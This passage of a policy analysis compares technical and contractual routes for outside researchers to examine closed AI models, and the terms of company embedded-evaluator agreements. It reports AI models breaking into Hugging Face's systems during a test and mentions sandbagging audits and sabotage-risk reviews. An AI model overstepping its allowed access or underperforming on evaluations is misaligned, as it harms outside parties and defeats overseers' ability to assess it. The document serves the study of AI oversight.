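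Full freedom also extends to people who want to get round a model's safeguards, as CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 notes.

### The designs side by side

| | Research interface | Remote activation experiments | Double-blind enclave | Cryptographic proof | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Outputs, probabilities, fine-tuning | Activations and gradients, to read or change | Whatever both sides approve; only outputs so far on a closed model | Only the fact proved | Everything except the training data |
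| Protection of weights | Strong | Strong if the server limits what it returns | Strong; encrypted in memory | Strong; they stay with the developer | None |
| Secrecy of the researcher's test | None | None | Good, if the evaluator trusts the hardware and verifier | Usually none | Complete |
| Proof that the right model was examined | None | None | Signed record of the software that ran | Mathematical, for the committed weights | The researcher holds the file |
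| Cost | Low for the researcher | Low per experiment; setting-up work for the company | About 7% slower, or 33% with activations; a lot of staff time | Up to 15 minutes a run at 13 billion parameters | Several high-end processors for the largest models |
| Maturity | Companies offer parts of it | In daily use on open models | Piloted on one small closed model | Research prototypes | Routine |

### The university group's experiment, run remotely

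Suppose the company installs a system like NDIF. Each of the group's 10,000 prompts contains a statement and asks the model whether it is true. The group first writes its code and removes the errors on an open model. Then:

1. The group sends the company its code, the prompts and a list showing which statements are true. This comes to about 20 megabytes of text.
2. The company's server runs the prompts. At each of the 100 layers it keeps the activations for the last token of each prompt.
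3. For each layer, the server trains a probe on 8,000 prompts and tests it on the other 2,000. It then deletes the activations.
4. The server returns the model's answers, a score for every prompt at every layer, and the probes themselves if the company agrees.

The largest probes that Goyal and colleagues used for lie detection had 30,000 parameters per block of the model. If the group's are the same size, the results are easy to add up:

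- 100 probes × 30,000 numbers × 2 bytes = 6 MB
- 10,000 prompts × 100 scores × 2 bytes = 2 MB

So about 8 megabytes, plus the short answers, leave the company's system instead of 12.3 terabytes of activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran one of their tests on a network that carried about 60 megabytes a second. At that speed, the activations would take more than two days to send and the results less than a second.

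The company might prefer to keep the probes and release only the scores, because the simplest kind of probe has one weight for each number in a layer's list, so its length would reveal the model's hidden width. The group could then no longer examine what the probes had learned or try them on new material on its own. To rule out the kind of false signal that Goyal and colleagues suspected in their own probes, the group would have to send further experiments, and the company would have to keep accepting them.

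A compromise would be to release the last-token activations from one promising layer, which the group could then study as it liked. The release would contain 10,000 lists of 12,288 numbers, or about 246 megabytes.

### The same experiment in an enclave

The company gives the group a dummy model that accepts the same commands as the real one but contains invented numbers, and the group writes its code against the dummy. The company and the group rent an enclave from a cloud provider that neither of them controls, and each checks the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software. The company sends in its weights, and the group sends in the prompts and the list of true statements. After both have approved the code, the enclave runs the model, trains the probes in encrypted memory and sends the scores to the group. The enclave then shuts down and its memory key disappears.

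The output is the same 2 megabytes of scores, or 8 with the probes, but the company never sees the prompts, and it sees the results only if both sides have agreed to that. The company can still fix the size and format of the output in advance, which leaves very little room to smuggle out weights.

For a single study, keeping the prompts secret is probably not worth the trouble, since the group will want to publish most of them. Secrecy becomes valuable if the group plans to test later versions of the model with the same statements. The signed record is a better reason to use an enclave. A company could run a remote experiment on a more honest model than the one it sells, and probes are poor at detecting such a switch. The record would help only if the group could confirm that the weights in the enclave match those in the commercial service.

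Enclaves suit a finished test better than open-ended research. In the 2024 pilot, people spent nearly 27 minutes agreeing on one simple computation. If researchers revised an experiment 50 times at that pace, the meetings alone would take 22 hours. The two sides could avoid most of this by approving a set of permitted operations once, as NNsight does, and letting researchers combine them freely. The pilot's organisers suggested adding NNsight so that researchers could propose tests without seeing the model's architecture.

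Neither run gives the group the honesty data, but the group could send code to that data in much the same way. Bucknall and Trager suggest letting researchers ask a limited number of times whether a given text is in a training set. According to MINT Research's summary, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that an evaluator write instructions for grading training examples, and that the developer apply them and report the scores. The group could ask a model on the company's server to sort the honesty examples by the kind of falsehood they discourage, and receive only the totals. To choose the categories, it would probably need to read a few hundred examples first, in a supervised room like the one where the authors' lawyers inspected OpenAI's data.

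## What have the companies' own access schemes allowed?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test, and it later let three outside researchers investigate the incident. They had six days to work on seven questions that they and the company had agreed on. They sent no queries to the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their findings.

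Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours in total, slightly less than Taylor and colleagues' auditors first spent on their sandbagging game, with little success. Those auditors could question their models, whereas records of an incident show only what the agents did. An investigator can find out whether a clearer instruction would have stopped the agents only by running the model again with that instruction. An investigator who can't do that must accept the company's explanation or leave the question open.

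Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders also need to test models earlier in development. Until recently they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to do earlier testing itself, but its point about timing is sound.

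### The September pledges

The details of the breach alarmed people in the field, and within weeks the heads of the leading companies were promising to give outsiders access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in a September essay to "ongoing, employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors banking regulators place inside large banks.

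Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. An open letter published six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to statements by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as well. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and sets five conditions:

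- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control. They have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- **Several viewpoints.** The company admits more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access. Redaction has a time limit and protects only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
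- **Protection from retaliation.** The company does not punish unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding survives them.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees would see if they were doing the same assessment, and can talk to staff one on one.

Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which have since become embedded evaluators, so the letter partly reflects what one side wanted from the negotiations. The letter also asks companies to give other independent researchers more access, with embedded evaluation as an addition to that access.

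The companies' joint commitment to the US government requires less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could plausibly keep that promise by hiring a consultancy to test a finished model, as several already did.

OpenAI then published its own principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages the risks of a given activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports each claim and whether training rewards a model for deception. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. These principles match the Forum's letter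 fairly well on what outsiders should ask, but they leave the company more control over what the public reads.

### What the agreements open

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the role as testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). METR's team started in October.

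OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research and METR, which had both worked with OpenAI before; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms that OpenAI and these organisations published.

| Agreement | People and time | What the company opens |
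|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six staff, from October 2026 | Company laptops, offices, and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Announced September 2026; both companies plan to invest over five years | Access "comparable to an employee's", including to models in training |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six staff, four months | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, test results |
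| OpenAI and Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, which Goodfire studies with its own software |
| OpenAI and METR | First phase covers one training run | Samples of checkpoints and of the model's recorded attempts at tasks |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain-of-thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |

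This is far more than the Hugging Face investigators had. Apollo's six people will spend a total of about 500 working days over four months, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigation. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to.

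Among the OpenAI agreements, only Goodfire's explicitly covers internals. Anthropic's arrangement with METR may include activations too, since Anthropic's own staff read them when checking models for safety. The Goodfire agreement could help raise the standard of access under the EU's Code of Practice. A company asked for activations in Europe would at least find it harder to call such access unprecedented.

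Goodfire is an odd precedent for watchdogs, though. Its findings will mainly go to OpenAI's researchers, who want to monitor and debug training runs, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The arrangement shows that outsiders can study a closed model's internals without disaster, but it doesn't show that a company will let them do so to tell the public something the company would rather keep quiet.

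The university group is not included in these schemes. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the organisations that take part, and the group would have to persuade one of those organisations to test its hypothesis. METR could conceivably run the group's 10,000 prompts inside OpenAI, or Apollo could examine some honesty data in the training data it receives. But this work would compete with the assessor's own, and the group could not publish until the assessor and the company had agreed on what to release.

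### The conditions attached

The table sets out the agreements whose conditions are clearest.

| Agreement | Payment | Publication and redaction | Talking to employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | METR has traditionally taken none from the companies it evaluates | METR publishes its own assessments. Anthropic has no veto but can redact certain categories | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
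| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic pays | Anthropic says it reviews and signs off reports by firms new to its models | Direct conversations |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | – | Two reports. OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Pre-approved staff; limits on publishing what they say |
| OpenAI and Transluce | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | One report. OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | – |

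Anthropic's written terms for METR are the most generous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) confirms that the team has six members and that Anthropic kept a right to redact. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes the redaction terms. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and information about model architectures. METR may tell readers whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what the passage contained.

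Transluce published the fullest account of its access terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access at any point, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

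That committee is a safeguard, because people with authority over the company will read findings the public cannot, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance. None of the six agreements is known to have an outside body judge a company's claim that data is too sensitive to share, as a national regulator does under the Digital Services Act.

### Who decides what the public reads?

In public, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies privately wanted significant control over publication.

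The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. This fear is reasonable, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded in one company from working in another at the same time. Evaluators are also targets for theft. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed the attackers got no sensitive information.

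A person who knew about past dealings with the companies gave Reuters an argument against such control. The information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information a company regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to disputes and redactions.

According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers can say when the cuts were large. Anthropic said that established evaluators decide their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve newer firms' reports while they learn how its models work. Both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. According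 to one contract that Reuters saw, companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Strict control was therefore a negotiating position, and at least some developers had apparently managed without it.

The sign-off rule is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Inexperience might justify letting the company correct errors before publication, but requiring its approval also lets it block correct conclusions. The firm most likely to fall under the rule is Faculty, the one Anthropic pays.

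METR's own reports show how much redaction can vary. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. Anthropic made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels but thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

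METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

That reason is probably sincere, which makes the dispute difficult. If a company has found a way to speed up its research with AI, the details are valuable to competitors, but outsiders need them to judge whether development is running ahead of safety work. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers know that METR's conclusion depends on hidden evidence, but they cannot tell whether another expert would have interpreted that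 evidence differently.

The redaction right also covered any non-public information, which was broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. The October assessment may have run under separate terms. Even so, METR's first major publication after moving in left out most of its best evidence, which suggests that the definition of what a company may remove matters more than promises about editorial control.

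Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. If the most worrying behaviour arises before release, as it did in the Hugging Face case, the public would learn of it from Transluce only if it persisted in a released model. In that case, the models breached an outside company during an internal test, which weakens any argument by OpenAI that a model nobody outside can use poses no danger to customers. OpenAI could also argue that describing such a model would reveal the company's plans.

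### Does OpenAI's pilot meet its pledge?

Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, although it will see internal information that outside evaluators have not generally had.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

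Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers that it declined. OpenAI might argue that the rule prevents one engineer's mistaken recollection from being published as the company's position. But the rule also means that an employee with something worrying to report has to expect OpenAI to hear about it, and may keep quiet as a result.

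OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Her description is accurate for the checkpoints and training records, which few outsiders had seen before. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

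The Forum's letter compares evaluators with senior staff who do the same kind of risk assessment. By that measure the pilot clearly falls short, since an OpenAI employee assessing risk would not need permission to ask a colleague a question. The comparison is also more precise than "employee-like", which a defender of the company could call vague because many employees cannot see every model or file either.

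Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot as valuable voluntary work, but concludes that it does not yet meet Altman's September commitment. He notes that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and does not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord calls only for a partnership with outside evaluators, so OpenAI can fairly say it has kept its word to the government.

### Evaluators' ties to the companies

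Anthropic had partly anticipated the criticism of its payment to Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

Accenture and Anthropic also have business ties beyond the payment. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group to sell Anthropic's models to large customers, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude. The Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator with other significant commercial business with the company, and the joint group surely counts as that. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI may make it good at finding faults that matter to customers, but a harsh report on Claude would damage a product that its consultants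 sell.

Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, although Goodfire may expect another offer. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also bought a small stake in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI has let a company partly owned by a competitor study its models. Apollo markets a monitoring tool called Watcher, and AI developers are among its likely customers.

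METR has avoided the problem of payment. It reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should let it survive a dispute with any one company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

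METR's reports give some reason to doubt that friendship has made it less critical. It told readers that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave, because statutes give them the power to be there, and Amodei's comparison with banking omits this power, which is what makes supervisors effective. The comparison is also slightly too favorable to banking, since supervisors' reports are generally confidential and METR already publishes more than supervisors do.

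Money may influence evaluators less than the wish to keep their access. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but it hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Every evaluator in the table is in a similar position. Nobody has shown that this has altered a finding, and evaluators also have reputations to protect. Still, an organisation that built its research programme around access to one company would have to think hard before publishing something that might end that access.

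### Three dismissals

Relations between evaluators and employees had already caused conflict at OpenAI, which dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. In October a former insider who helps whistleblowers criticised the dismissals in *Fortune*. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the dismissals show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies.

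OpenAI had understandable reasons to want confidentiality. METR was working with Anthropic at the time, and an employee who informally shares secrets with an evaluator bypasses any limits the company has negotiated with it. Few employers would tolerate that, whatever the motive. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR a few weeks later, so it evidently did not consider METR itself untrustworthy.

The counterargument is that evaluators depend on what employees tell them. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, so a conversation that is part of the job at Anthropic could get someone fired at OpenAI. How far that comparison holds depends on what the three disclosed, since details of a dangerous incident would be much easier to defend than plans for a future product. But an OpenAI employee who followed the dispute and then read Apollo's rules on approved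 contacts would probably be careful about speaking to any assessor.

Existing whistleblower laws offer only partial protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It covers reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act, but not reports to METR. EU law on reporting breaches of the AI Act likewise mainly protects reports to the company or the authorities, and protects disclosure to others only in limited circumstances.

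### The delay to British testing

The UK AI Security Institute temporarily lost its early access in the autumn of 2026, after the US government asked for the institute's tests of new American models to be delayed. The White House reversed its position in October.

The American government has an interest in knowing what a powerful model can do before foreign officials test it, particularly if the model can break into computer systems. Britain answers that its institute has tested many such models without known harm, and that people in Britain will use them and face the risks. No statute supported either government's position, so a request from Washington was enough to interrupt the institute's work.

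This dispute differs from the others because the companies did not start it. Even a developer that wanted outside testing might have had to choose between a foreign institute and its own government. Evaluators with foreign staff face the same risk when they work inside the companies. A promise of employee-like access is worth little to them if a company's own foreign employees can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's did in June.

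### Would a legal right have settled these disputes?

A legal right of access would have helped most in disputes over which researchers get access and what they can see. If a statute had let qualified researchers test the model behind the Hugging Face breach, they would not have been limited to questions that the company accepted. The US National Transportation Safety Board can similarly examine and test aircraft parts after a crash. Manufacturers help with the technical work, but the board writes the report. AI investigators would also need help from the developer's engineers, because the developer would still know its own systems best.

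The law could also have made the September pledges enforceable without creating a new right, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If OpenAI wrote employee-level access for evaluators into its framework, California's Attorney General could act if the company failed to provide it. OpenAI could later weaken the commitment, but would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A post on social media creates no such duty, and an evaluator could not sue over it.

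A right to see information would not by itself have settled the arguments about publication. METR saw the evidence at Anthropic but could not publish most of it. A statute would need to define what a company may redact and name someone other than the company to decide disputes, perhaps a regulator who can read the full text. It might also set an expiry date for redactions, because a training method that is valuable this year may be common knowledge in two years. The regulator would probably side with the company on some passages, as judges often do with technical evidence, and METR's report might still have had large gaps. But the public would know that someone with no stake in the outcome had checked the redactions.

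A right of access would make evaluators less dependent on invitations, so a university group with its own grant could publish a harsh finding without losing its next project. But it would not pay for evaluations or make evaluators neutral. Accenture would still have a conflict of interest because it does other business with Anthropic.

The three dismissed researchers would have needed a different law that treated qualified evaluators as lawful recipients of safety concerns. Such a law could require evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential while protecting the employee who spoke to them. A right of access might have made some informal disclosures unnecessary, because METR could have asked the company for the records directly. But METR could not have requested records it did not know existed, and often only people inside a company can tell an outsider what to ask for.

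A British statute might have helped the AI Security Institute somewhat. The companies could have told Washington that the law required them to submit models sold in Britain, which is a stronger reply than saying they had agreed to. If the White House had then turned its request into an export order, the companies would probably have obeyed it despite the British law. The statute would have been more useful for models already on sale in Britain, because the institute or a university could have kept testing the version that British customers were using.
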